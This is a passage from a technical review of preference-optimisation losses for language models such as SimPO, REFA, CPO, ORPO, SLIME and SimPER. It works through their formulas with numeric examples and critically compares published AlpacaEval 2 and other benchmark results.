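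A large margin also makes score differences larger than people's preferences support. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response to another and the dataset records their votes in that proportion. The score difference that minimizes the loss is 1.10 with no margin, 1.78 with γ = 1, and 3.70 with γ = 3. Without a margin, a difference of 3.70 would correspond to a 98% preference. Meng and colleagues suspect such a trade-off between separating responses and keeping likelihoods well calibrated, but leave it for future work.

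*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term to SimPO that discourages the total probability of the two responses from changing. The term targets the leak directly, but it compares the policy with a reference model, so the method is no longer reference-free.

### REFA's objection to dividing by length

Gupta and colleagues accept that reference-free methods need length normalisation, but argue that it creates a new shortcut. The later tokens of a coherent response are often easier to predict than the early ones, because the preceding text narrows down what can follow. If the first 10 tokens have an average log-probability of −2.0 and all later ones −0.5, the response averages −1.25 after 20 tokens and −0.65 after 100, so a shorter version scores lower. Since the loss falls when the rejected response's score falls, Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce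 the loss by ending poor responses early, without learning what is wrong with them.

Their evidence is a plot of average uncertainty (the negative of the average log-probability) against length for UltraFeedback responses. Uncertainty falls as length grows for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SimPO's correlation of 0.34 is consistent with this trend.

How this affects training is much less certain. The paper's proof takes the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's length, but the responses in a dataset have fixed lengths. Training can only change the probability of ending at each point. If the policy becomes more likely to stop after 50 tokens of a 200-token rejected response, the token that comes next becomes less probable and the response's score falls. This would also lower the scores of long chosen responses, so it would reduce the loss mainly when the rejected responses are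 longer. Training also pushes the policy toward longer responses, because it makes the tokens of a rejected response less probable, including the marker that ends it.

Gupta and colleagues call the link between length and uncertainty a conjecture. They state it only for some set of coherent responses and say it may fail for unfamiliar subjects, incoherent text or adversarial prompts, but the proof requires it to hold for every rejected response. The lengths of finished answers are also inconclusive evidence. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers compared with the starting model and shortened Llama-3-Instruct's by 5%. A direct test would measure whether training makes the policy more likely to stop partway through rejected responses.

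To prevent early endings, REFA adds a penalty for each response y, whether chosen or rejected:

λ × P(ending at |y|) × max(0, T − |y|)

Here P is the policy's probability of the end marker at the point where the response stops, and T is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. In the running example T is 100, so only the 40-token rejected response has a penalty. With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and an ending probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.0027, much smaller than SimPO's loss of 1.04 on the pair. The penalty would be the same if people had preferred the short response, so it also discourages concise answers that people like.

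The clearest test of the penalty varied λ for Mistral-Base. Responses became longer as λ rose, and the best balance of scores came at a moderate λ of around 5 × 10⁻⁵. Comparisons between REFA and SimPO are harder to interpret because REFA also compares whole sets of responses. REFA-Dynamic's length-controlled win rate was 22.8% for Mistral-Base, compared with SimPO's 21.5%, and 25.6% for Llama-3-Base, compared with SimPO's 22.0%. For Mistral-Instruct, the two methods were nearly equal, at 32.5% and 32.1%.

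The largest gap between REFA and SimPO, 49.7% to 44.7% for Llama-3-Instruct, may come more from the labels than from the loss. Gupta and colleagues labelled their responses with a newer reward model but took SimPO's score from its 2024 paper, which used labels from PairRM. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM had raised SimPO's score from 44.7% to 53.7%. REFA reached 52.2% after three rounds of generating and labelling new responses.

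Changing the penalty can also make responses shorter. Replacing it with −λ log P(ending at |y|) rewards the policy for stopping where the training responses stop, and average length fell as λ rose. Another version, which steers responses towards a budget of 128 to 512 tokens, brought average length close to the target, although strict enforcement lowered the win rate. These controls help developers who have to limit the cost of each answer, whether or not the conjecture is right.

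### Evidence on length since 2024

Length normalisation has become a standard remedy for DPO's sensitivity to length, and *SteadyThought* (2026) still presents SimPO's loss as the answer to that problem. More recent tests suggest that length normalisation affects quality less than the 2024 ablation implied.

The most useful comparison comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*. Their method has the same form as SimPO but learns a separate margin for each pair. They trained it with and without dividing by length, searching β from 0.01 to 0.1 for sums and from 2 to 10 for averages. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

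| Setup | Sum | Average | Change in response length with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.9% | 17.8% | −50% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 28.1% | 28.0% | −33% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.0% | 41.3% | −23% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 48.3% | 52.3% | −21% |

Averaging the token log-probabilities instead of summing them made responses much shorter in every setup, but it raised the length-corrected score by at most 4.9 points, and in one setup not at all. Summing gave a raw win rate 7 to 10 points higher in every setup except Mistral-Base. So whether averaging looks like an improvement depends partly on whether the evaluation corrects for length.

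SimPO can also do reasonably well without dividing by length. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates of 30.5% and 42.4% without the division in two setups. These results make the 11.9% and 19.1% from the 2024 ablation look less typical, though they don't measure what the division adds.

Removing all preference for length would be a mistake, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *BA-DPO* (2026) studied this with MultiPref, whose labels come from people. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, and one with 8 billion wrote answers 68 tokens longer. R-DPO, which adds an explicit length penalty to DPO, removed 77 to 89% of the increase, but on held-out pairs that differed in length, the policy tended to favour the shorter response. For the larger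 model, the judge's scores followed the methods' average lengths, so they could not show whether the shorter answers had lost anything of value.

### Setting the margin

Tuning SimPO's margin takes a lot of compute. Jang and colleagues reran SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the margin γ between 0.3 and 1.4 and found that its AlpacaEval 2 scores were highly sensitive to γ. Their full search covered 18 combinations of β and γ and took 27 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 6 hours to tune DPO.

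Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ξ-DPO* that the right γ depends on how far apart the chosen and rejected responses are in the dataset. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on pairs with small reward gaps and on pairs with large ones, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Data | β | Win rate at γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

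The rows differ in β as well as in the type of data, which may explain why the margin appears to matter a lot for close pairs and hardly at all for distant ones. A γ of 6 requires a typical chosen token to be about 20 times as probable as a typical rejected one when β = 2, but less than twice as probable when β = 10. The collapse in the first row may therefore come from an unreasonable target rather than from the type of data.

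Fan and colleagues also show that β affects which pairs drive training, as well as setting the scale. A larger β filters out pairs that the policy already separates well and concentrates training on misranked ones. For example, at a difference of 0.5 in average log-probability and with no margin, β times the error weight is 0.38 when β is 5 but only 0.07 when β is 10. Their method replaces the margin with a target for a ratio, the difference between the two average log-probabilities divided by the absolute value of their sum. In the running example, the ratio is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. This ratio always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on β, so a developer can choose the target from the ratios that the starting model gives on the dataset.

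Other methods give each pair its own margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) sets larger margins for clear-cut pairs and smaller ones for ambiguous pairs, and includes a version for SimPO. Because a lower margin reduces the loss on every pair, unconstrained training would lower the margins without limit. The paper therefore penalises margins that stray too far from a common baseline. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the stronger pair's score difference to exceed the weaker pair's.

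Jang and colleagues train a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones and use it to set the margin. In the version without length normalisation, the margin is β times the difference between the two responses' log odds of being chosen. This leaves only β to tune and cuts the hyperparameter search from 27 hours to 11. But in the length-normalised version, a well-tuned SimPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in three of the four setups, by 2.2 to 4.8 points. The learned margin did better only on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, by 52.3% to 50.7%.

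A constant margin therefore remains a reasonable choice for anyone who can run the search. It makes sense to tune β first with γ = 0, then try a few values of γ/β up to about 0.8, the largest ratio in the 2024 settings. Searching over the ratio keeps the required gap in token probabilities the same when β changes. If the chosen responses' log-likelihood falls steeply as the ratio rises, the margin is probably too large.

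## Adding an imitation term, changing the curve or using more responses

SimPO changes the score but keeps the logistic curve and compares two responses at a time. Other methods add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, replace the curve, or compare more than two responses at once.

### CPO's imitation term

CPO adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response to the plain loss:

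−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_w|x)

The last part is the imitation term, and λ sets its weight. The plain loss can fall while both responses lose probability, but the imitation term rises whenever the chosen response becomes less probable. A gradient step now moves the parameters in the direction

[βσ(−d) + λ] ∇ log π(y_w|x) − βσ(−d) ∇ log π(y_l|x)

With g_w and g_l as the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, a small step makes the chosen response more probable if

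(1 + λ/(βσ(−d))) ‖g_w‖² > g_w·g_l

Setting λ to zero recovers the plain loss's condition. As training separates the pair, the error weight shrinks, which makes the factor in brackets grow. The imitation term therefore has the most influence on pairs that the policy already ranks well.

The imitation term may limit a fall in the chosen response's probability without preventing it. In the earlier example with exclamation marks, the chosen response starts at 33%, and unlimited training with the plain loss drives it towards zero. With β = 1 and λ = 0.1, it settles at 5%. With λ = 1, it settles at 32%, but the rejected response also stays at 29%. A strong imitation term protects the chosen response here partly by stopping the policy from learning the preference.

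The effect of λ depends on whether the program sums the imitation term over the response's tokens or averages it. For the earlier pair, with log-likelihoods of −40 and −35 and β = 0.1, the preference loss pushes each log-likelihood with a force of 0.062. At λ = 1, a summed imitation term adds 1 to the push on the chosen response, so training is almost entirely imitation. If the program averages the term over the response's 40 tokens, it adds only 0.025.

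Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced CPO in 2024 for machine translation. For each source sentence, they had a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA. They used automatic quality metrics to select the best translation as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. After training on about 22,000 sentences, the model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of the annual WMT translation competition on several test sets. They evaluated the model with some of the same metrics they had used to select the training pairs, which probably inflated its scores.

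A later comparison suggests that imitation terms help preserve mathematical skill. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, tested several methods on the GSM8K mathematics problems. CPO and SLiC have an imitation term, while DPO and SimPO do not. A later subsection explains SimPER, their own method.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
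| SimPO | 22.2% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| CPO | 33.1% | 46.9% | 67.4% |
| SLiC | 33.7% | 48.8% | 66.6% |
| SimPER | 33.0% | 51.0% | 68.6% |

The table leaves out Mistral-Instruct because the paper prints identical figures for DPO and SimPO on four tests in a row, which looks like a copying error. CPO and SLiC had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setup, so preserving mathematical ability may have made them worse at chat. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the imitation term.

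Developers also add an imitation term to DPO. *RedOne* (2025), which describes a language model for social networks, gives the term a weight of 0.3. *Keepace.ai* (2026) uses one in a model for sports and health to keep the policy close to the tasks it learned in supervised fine-tuning. However, the term trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including those chosen only because the alternative was worse.

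### ORPO and the use of odds

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, starting from a base model. Let p be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, which is the probability of a typical token. The loss is

−log p_w − λ log σ(log(p_w/(1 − p_w)) − log(p_l/(1 − p_l)))

Here λ multiplies the preference term, so setting it to zero leaves only supervised fine-tuning. No value of λ recovers the plain loss. Deleting the imitation term and replacing the log odds with log p would give SimPO with β = 1 and no margin.

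The log odds equal log p − log(1 − p). When p is small, −log(1 − p) is about p, so the log odds are close to the log-likelihood, log p. If two average log-likelihoods are −4.0 and −4.2, they differ by 0.2, and the corresponding log odds differ by 0.203. For whole-response probabilities such as e^(−40), the −log(1 − p) term would be far too small to matter.

But ORPO uses typical token probabilities, which are often large. In the last section's running example, the average log-likelihoods are −0.8 and −1.0, so p is 0.449 for the chosen response and 0.368 for the rejected one. Their log odds differ by 0.338, or 1.7 times the difference in log-likelihood. The slope of the log odds with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. Using odds therefore strengthens the updates for text to which the policy already assigns high probability.

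With λ = 0.1, most of the training signal in this example comes from imitation. The imitation term raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a gradient of size 1, and the preference term adds 0.076. The preference term also lowers the rejected response's average log-probability, with a gradient of size 0.066.

Hong, Lee and Thorne, who introduced ORPO in 2024, had found that supervised fine-tuning of a small model on chosen responses alone made the rejected responses more probable too, presumably because the two kinds of response have so much in common. ORPO's preference term counteracts this while the model is learning to follow instructions. In their main experiment, a Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO only on UltraFeedback scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model. This showed that one training stage could produce a competitive chatbot,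 but the two models also had different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that odds work better than log-likelihoods.

### SLIME

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) also aims to keep the chosen response from losing probability, but it protects the rejected response's tokens as well. Rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so pushing their tokens' probabilities towards zero could damage grammar or formatting that good responses need.

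SLIME's loss has three parts. One is an imitation term with weight λ_w. Another penalises very improbable tokens in the rejected response, averaging this quantity over its tokens:

λ_l × [log(1 + e^(−log π(t) − δ))]^p

Here π(t) is the token's probability given the text before it, δ sets a threshold, and the exponent p sets how steeply the penalty grows. With the paper's settings, δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, the bracketed quantity raised to the power p is 0.4 for a token with a probability of 0.29 and 21 for one with a probability of 0.01.

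The remaining part separates the two responses. Let Δ be the difference between their average log-probabilities:

λ_d × max(0, m_h − Δ) × σ(−κ(Δ − m_s))

The middle factor stops training on a pair once Δ reaches the hard margin m_h, set to 1.5. The last factor reduces the loss more gradually around the soft margin m_s, set to 1. As κ approaches zero, the last factor becomes a constant 1/2 and leaves a hinge loss, which the next subsection describes, but no setting gives the logistic loss.

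Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades answers in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. In Arena-Hard, it compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a baseline model.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
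| | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest on MT-Bench, but its error ranges on Arena-Hard overlapped with DPO's for all three models. DPO and SimPO were each run at only one setting, and SimPO's score of 0.7 for Gemma may reflect a poor choice of setting.

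In SLIME's ablation on Gemma, removing the imitation term lowered the MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, which is close to DPO's score. Removing any other single component gave scores between 5.74 and 5.90. Changing the exponent p from 2.5 to other values between 1 and 3 gave scores from 5.66 to 5.86 in no clear order, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. SLIME has at least seven constants to tune, which is a lot of work for a benefit that may come mostly from the imitation term.

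### Hinge and squared curves

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair changes the score difference d. Training increases d when the slope is negative and decreases it when the slope is positive.

| Curve | Loss | Slope at d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−d)) | −0.881 | −0.500 | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
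| Squared | (d − 1)² | −6 | −2 | 2 | 8 |

The logistic curve keeps pushing the difference d upwards however large it gets, while the hinge stops once d reaches 1. The squared curve pulls a difference of 5 back towards 1 more strongly than it pushes up a difference of −2, even though the pair at 5 is already ranked correctly. This prevents differences from growing without limit, but it also adjusts pairs that may need no correction.

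The minimum of each curve also depends differently on how much people disagree. The logistic loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.10 if 75% of people prefer one response, and at 4.60 if 99% do. For the squared loss, these values are 0.50 and 0.98. The hinge loss is lowest at 1 in both cases, so its scores show which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is.

SLiC-HF, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the hinge directly to log-likelihoods:

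max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x))

and adds an imitation term. On the Reddit summarization task it improved on supervised fine-tuning and was competitive with reinforcement learning. RRHF, from the same year, uses average log-probabilities and sets the margin δ to zero, so it stops pushing as soon as the order is right. It sums the hinge over every pair in a ranked list of responses and imitates the best one. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, its results were comparable to those of PPO. Neither method can give back the plain loss without replacing the hinge.

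### Why the curves behave alike near zero

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC into one family. Each applies some curve f to βρ, where ρ is DPO's log-ratio difference: the policy's log-likelihood difference minus the reference's. For a smooth curve and a small βρ,

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ²

The linear term pushes the chosen response above the rejected one. The quadratic term pulls ρ back towards zero, where the policy agrees with the reference. For the logistic curve the expansion, with d = βρ, is

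0.693 − 0.5d + 0.125d² = 0.125(d − 2)² + 0.193

This approximation to the logistic loss is a squared loss in the difference d, with a target of 2. At d = 0.5 it is accurate to three decimal places (0.474). At d = 5 it gives 1.32, while the true loss is 0.007. The logistic and squared losses therefore behave alike early in DPO training, when every difference is close to zero, but differ later.

The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| measures how strongly a curve f keeps the policy near the reference for a given β. It is 0.5 for the logistic curve and 1 for the squared curve, so the logistic curve needs twice the β to have the same effect near zero. Comparing curves at the same β is therefore unfair.

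For the plain reference-free loss, the same algebra applies to the difference between the policy's own log-likelihoods for the two responses. The quadratic term pulls the responses towards equal probability, which is a poor substitute for a reference when one of them is gibberish. The approximation may also fail from the first training step, because this difference is already large for many pairs.

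Tang and colleagues compared six curves on summarization, all with a reference model. They evaluated each run every 2,000 steps up to 20,000, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. With every curve, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were of similar height and came at a similar KL divergence, but the squared curve did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, with a PaLM 2 model judging 2,000 summaries, the curves again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of curve.

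These results weaken the case that the logistic curve made the collapse in the T5 experiment unavoidable. A developer who can evaluate many checkpoints and values of β may gain little by changing the curve. For a long run without such checks, the squared loss is safer because it has a finite target even when every label agrees.

### SimPER

Xiao and colleagues drop both the logarithm and the sigmoid. Their loss is

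−p_w + p_l

where p is again the probability of a typical token. This is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The loss has no β, margin or other constant, although a developer still has to choose the learning rate and the length of training. In the running example it is −0.449 + 0.368, or −0.081.

SimPER can be read as using a straight-line curve, f(d) = −d, with p as the score. Since p lies between 0 and 1, d lies between −1 and 1. Over that range the logistic curve's slope only varies from −0.73 to −0.27, so putting the sigmoid back would have a limited effect. The larger change is using p instead of its logarithm as the score, which no setting can undo.

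The gradient of p is the gradient of the average log-probability multiplied by p. The example's chosen response therefore gets a weight of 0.449 and its rejected response 0.368. If training lowers the rejected response's average to −3, its weight falls to 0.05, while the chosen response's weight is unaffected. SimPER then behaves much like an imitation term. SimPO always gives the two averages equal and opposite weights, which shrink as the gap between the averages grows.

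The paper's explanation is less convincing. It argues that DPO and SimPO divide the rejected response's gradient by its probability, so the update becomes huge as that probability approaches zero. But the gradient of a probability shrinks in proportion to the probability, which cancels the division, so the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the network's outputs has a fixed upper limit. SimPER differs from DPO and SimPO in that it stops lowering the probability of responses that are already improbable.

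The drawback is that a chosen response with an average of −3 also gets a weight of only 0.05, even if the policy badly misranks the pair. The logistic loss would give such a pair more weight.

On Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, SimPER reduced the chosen response's likelihood less than SimPO did at any of the settings tried. SimPER also had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. Adding a reference model to SimPER lowered GSM8K accuracy from 51.0% to 45.2% on Llama-3-Base and from 31.9% to 26.9% on Mistral-Base, but slightly improved results on some other tests. (The 31.9% is from the ablation and differs slightly from the figure in the main results.)

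LG AI Research, a South Korean laboratory, has used SimPER in several released models. *EXAONE Deep* (2025) describes a preference stage with 20,000 examples, before reinforcement learning. In *EXAONE 4.0* (2025), the preference stage came after reinforcement learning, which had improved reasoning but worsened performance on other tasks. The model generated 4 to 16 responses per prompt, and LG picked the chosen and rejected ones using a mix of rewards for correctness, preference, language consistency and brevity.

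The laboratory then extended the loss to whole groups. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) introduces GrouPER, which minimises

−(1/G) Σ A_i p_i

over G responses to a prompt. A_i runs from −1 for the lowest-scoring response to 1 for the highest. Rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 1, for example, become 1, 0.43, 0.14 and −1. With two responses, the loss is half of SimPER's. The formula first standardises the rewards, but the rescaling that follows cancels this step. It also stretches every group to the full range, so rewards of 5.1 and 5.0 produce the same push as 8 and 1.

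*EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using GrouPER with four responses for text, where the data often contain several rejected responses. For images, the laboratory used DPO because it wanted the stability of a reference model. The report shows that GrouPER is practical at scale, but one developer's use of it is weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned alternative.

### Comparing one set with another

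A dataset with four rated responses per prompt contains more information than a single pair. REFA-Dynamic uses it by comparing the responses rated above the prompt's average, Y⁺, with the rest, Y⁻. The loss follows from Luce's choice rule, under which a person picks response y from a set with probability proportional to e^(s(y)). The probability that the pick comes from Y⁺ is the share of the total strength that Y⁺ holds. Taking the negative logarithm gives

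−log [Σ⁺ e^(s(y)) / (Σ⁺ e^(s(y)) + γ Σ⁻ e^(s(y)))]

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are sums over the two sets and γ weights the rejected one. With one response in each set and γ = 1, this becomes

−log [e^(s_w) / (e^(s_w) + e^(s_l))] = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

which is the pairwise logistic loss, with REFA-Dynamic's length-normalised scores.

Suppose the chosen responses have scores of 0 and −1, and the rejected ones −1 and −2. The chosen set's total strength is 1 + e^(−1), or 1.368, and the rejected set's is e^(−1) + e^(−2), or 0.503. The chosen share is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Comparing every chosen response with every rejected one instead gives differences of 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the mean of the four pairwise losses is 0.362. The two approaches also train different responses:

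| Response | Score | Push under the set loss | Push under the mean of four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0 | +0.197 | +0.097 |
| Chosen | −1 | +0.072 | +0.192 |
| Rejected | −1 | −0.197 | −0.192 |
| Rejected | −2 | −0.072 | −0.097 |

The set loss and the pairwise losses both push down hardest on the rejected response with the higher score. But the set loss mostly raises the chosen response that already scores well, while the pairwise losses mostly raise the one with the lower score. Gupta and colleagues describe the set loss as lifting all the chosen responses together, but it can fall almost to zero when only one of them scores well. If the chosen scores are 10 and −10 and both rejected scores are −1, the set loss is 0.00003 and the mean pairwise loss is 4.5. This helps if a poor response has slipped into the chosen set, but hurts if the policy should learn several good ways to answer.

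The loss also depends on how many responses are in each set. With one chosen and three rejected responses, equal scores give a loss of ln 4, or 1.386, when γ is 1. Setting γ to 1/3 restores the usual 0.693.

W-REFA, a weighted version, adds α(r − r̄) to each score, where r is the response's rating and r̄ is the prompt's average rating. For a single pair with γ = 1, the formula as written gives −log σ(d + α(r_w − r_l)). This adds the rating gap to the score difference, whereas Llama 2's margin subtracts it. A pair with a large rating gap therefore gets less weight than a pair with a small one, but developers usually want the opposite.

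### Matching ratings or a full ranking

InfoNCA, a method from 2024, turns the ratings into a target distribution instead of splitting the responses into two sets. Ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 give targets proportional to e⁵, e⁴, e² and e¹, or about 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. Training minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ p_i(target) log p_i(model)

where p_i(model) is response i's share of the total strength among the four. The original method measures strength relative to a reference model. Gupta and colleagues also define a reference-free version, REFA-InfoNCA.

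With two responses, the loss is the pairwise logistic loss with a soft label, σ(r_w − r_l), as the target probability for the chosen response. The loss is lowest when the score difference equals the rating difference. It reduces to the ordinary loss only when the target probability is 1.

Gupta and colleagues object that InfoNCA keeps some probability on bad responses, while REFA-Dynamic's loss falls as the probability of every rejected response approaches zero. Pushing those probabilities toward zero is an advantage only if the labels are certain. When ratings are noisy or people disagree, InfoNCA's finite target avoids the unlimited gaps that make the logistic loss risky. However, InfoNCA needs ratings whose differences are meaningful in size, since doubling every rating would square the target odds.

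The Plackett-Luce model needs only a ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, first the best response from the whole list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

Σ_k [log Σ_(j≥k) e^(s_j) − s_k]

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce loss reduces to the pairwise logistic loss because the last pick is certain. If a person ranks the four responses with scores of 0, −1, −1 and −2 in that order, the loss is 0.627 + 0.862 + 0.313, or 1.80. Equal scores would give ln 24, or 3.18, because four responses have 24 possible orders. Unlike the set loss, Plackett-Luce trains the model on the order of two good responses, even when they are nearly equal and their order is arbitrary.

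Four responses make six pairs, but those pairs have only three independent score differences. Training on all four therefore gives at most three times as many differences per prompt as a single pair, for about twice the computation. It also exposes the policy to more kinds of mistake, and comparing a middling answer with several others can show how good it is. The benefit is largest when the responses already exist, as in UltraFeedback, where choosing one pair discards half of them. When a developer has to pay for each response and its label, spending the same money on new prompts may improve the policy more.

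## Testing a new method against the plain loss

To show that a new method's additions are worth having, a developer has to compare it with the plain loss on the same data and with the same amount of tuning. Published comparisons rarely allow this, because most of them leave the plain loss out. (The T5 summarization experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is an exception.)

### The comparison table in SimPO

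Several later papers build on the comparison that Meng and colleagues published with SimPO. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. They estimate how often the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, would prefer the model's answer to its own if both were equally long, so 50% would put the model level with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
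|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

Three of the Llama-3-Base figures are probably in the wrong rows. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives 12.3 for CPO, 12.1 for SLiC-HF and 10.8 for RRHF. The appendix figures are more plausible, because CPO's responses were the longest in that setting and its raw win rate there (13.7%) is higher than its length-controlled one.

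The plain loss is missing, and neither of the two methods closest to it is a good substitute. CPO adds an imitation term, and Meng and colleagues fixed its weight λ at 1 instead of tuning it, which may have let imitation dominate training. Yuan and colleagues added an imitation term to DPO on Llama-3-Base and tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5. The best weight, 0.03, raised the score from 24.3% to 26.1%. At 0.5, the term was already about as large as DPO's own loss.

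SimPO without length normalisation is the plain loss plus a target margin, and SimPO with γ = 0 is the plain loss plus length normalisation. Meng and colleagues tested each addition alone and both together, but not the plain loss itself, so their results don't show how much either addition improves on it.

### A rerun with different scores

Yuan and colleagues reran several of these methods for their 2026 paper on HyPO. The table gives each method's scores, with the change from the 2024 figures in brackets.

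| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 (+7.5) | 35.1 (+8.3) | 24.3 (+6.1) | 40.9 (+0.6) |
| CPO | 13.1 (+3.3) | 34.9 (+11.1) | 22.3 (+11.5) | 38.1 (+9.2) |
| SLiC-HF | 11.6 (+0.7) | 32.4 (+8.3) | 19.8 (+7.5) | 36.7 (+9.8) |
| SimPO | 27.3 (+5.8) | 38.4 (+6.3) | 30.7 (+8.7) | 46.0 (+1.3) |

SimPO still ranks first and DPO second among these four methods in every setting, but the gaps between methods changed considerably. DPO's lead over CPO shrank from 11.4 points to 2.8 on Llama-3-Instruct and grew from 5.3 to 9.5 on Mistral-Base.

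The judge, the preference data and extra tuning do not explain the higher scores. Both papers used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, with the same sampling temperatures for the trained models. Both used UltraFeedback in the Base settings, and in the Instruct settings Yuan and colleagues used pairs that Meng and colleagues had released. Yuan and colleagues tried two learning rates and two values of β per method, and all four of their combinations for DPO were among the 12 that Meng and colleagues had searched.

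Yuan and colleagues trained their own starting models for the Base settings, which could account for part of the rise on Llama-3-Base, but not for the rise on Mistral-Instruct, where both papers started from the same released model and all four methods gained at least 6 points. Yuan and colleagues also used newer software to generate the answers, chose settings by validation loss, and took some SimPO checkpoints from Meng and colleagues instead of training them. A smaller λ might explain CPO's unusually large gains, but Yuan and colleagues describe searching over only the learning rate and β, and they don't explain the higher scores.

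The new Mistral-Base models improved on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on Arena-Hard, where DPO's win rate fell from 10.4% to 7.9% and SimPO's from 16.6% to 11.2%.

Jang and colleagues, also in 2026, report scores much closer to the originals. On Mistral-Instruct they give 25.4% for DPO, 25.1% for CPO and 32.8% for SimPO. Even so, their score for Llama-3-Instruct before any preference training is 22.9%, compared with 26.0% in 2024. The model is the same, so the 3.1-point difference must come from how the answers were generated and judged.

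Other papers' results differ by more. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) evaluated an existing SimPO checkpoint of Gemma-2-9B and found AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 60.4% and 55.6%, compared with the 72.4% and 65.9% that Meng and colleagues reported. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives SimPO a length-controlled score of 25.9%, while Meng and colleagues reported 53.7% with the same base model and preference data. The 25.9% is slightly below the score they reported for the model before preference training. *Conditional Equivalence* ranks its own method 0.66 points above SimPO.

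A score from one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for a method trained in another. Copying baselines can also spread mistakes. The main table in Cho and colleagues' paper repeats the 2024 figures for the older methods, including the doubtful 10.8% for CPO.

### Tuning, random seeds and stopping points

Gaps of a few points are uncertain even within one paper, because some methods may be tuned more than others. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method, combined with each method's own constants, which made 12 combinations each for DPO and CPO, 16 each for ORPO and RRHF, 48 for SimPO and 64 for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF did poorly despite having the most combinations, so the size of the search does not determine the ranking by itself.

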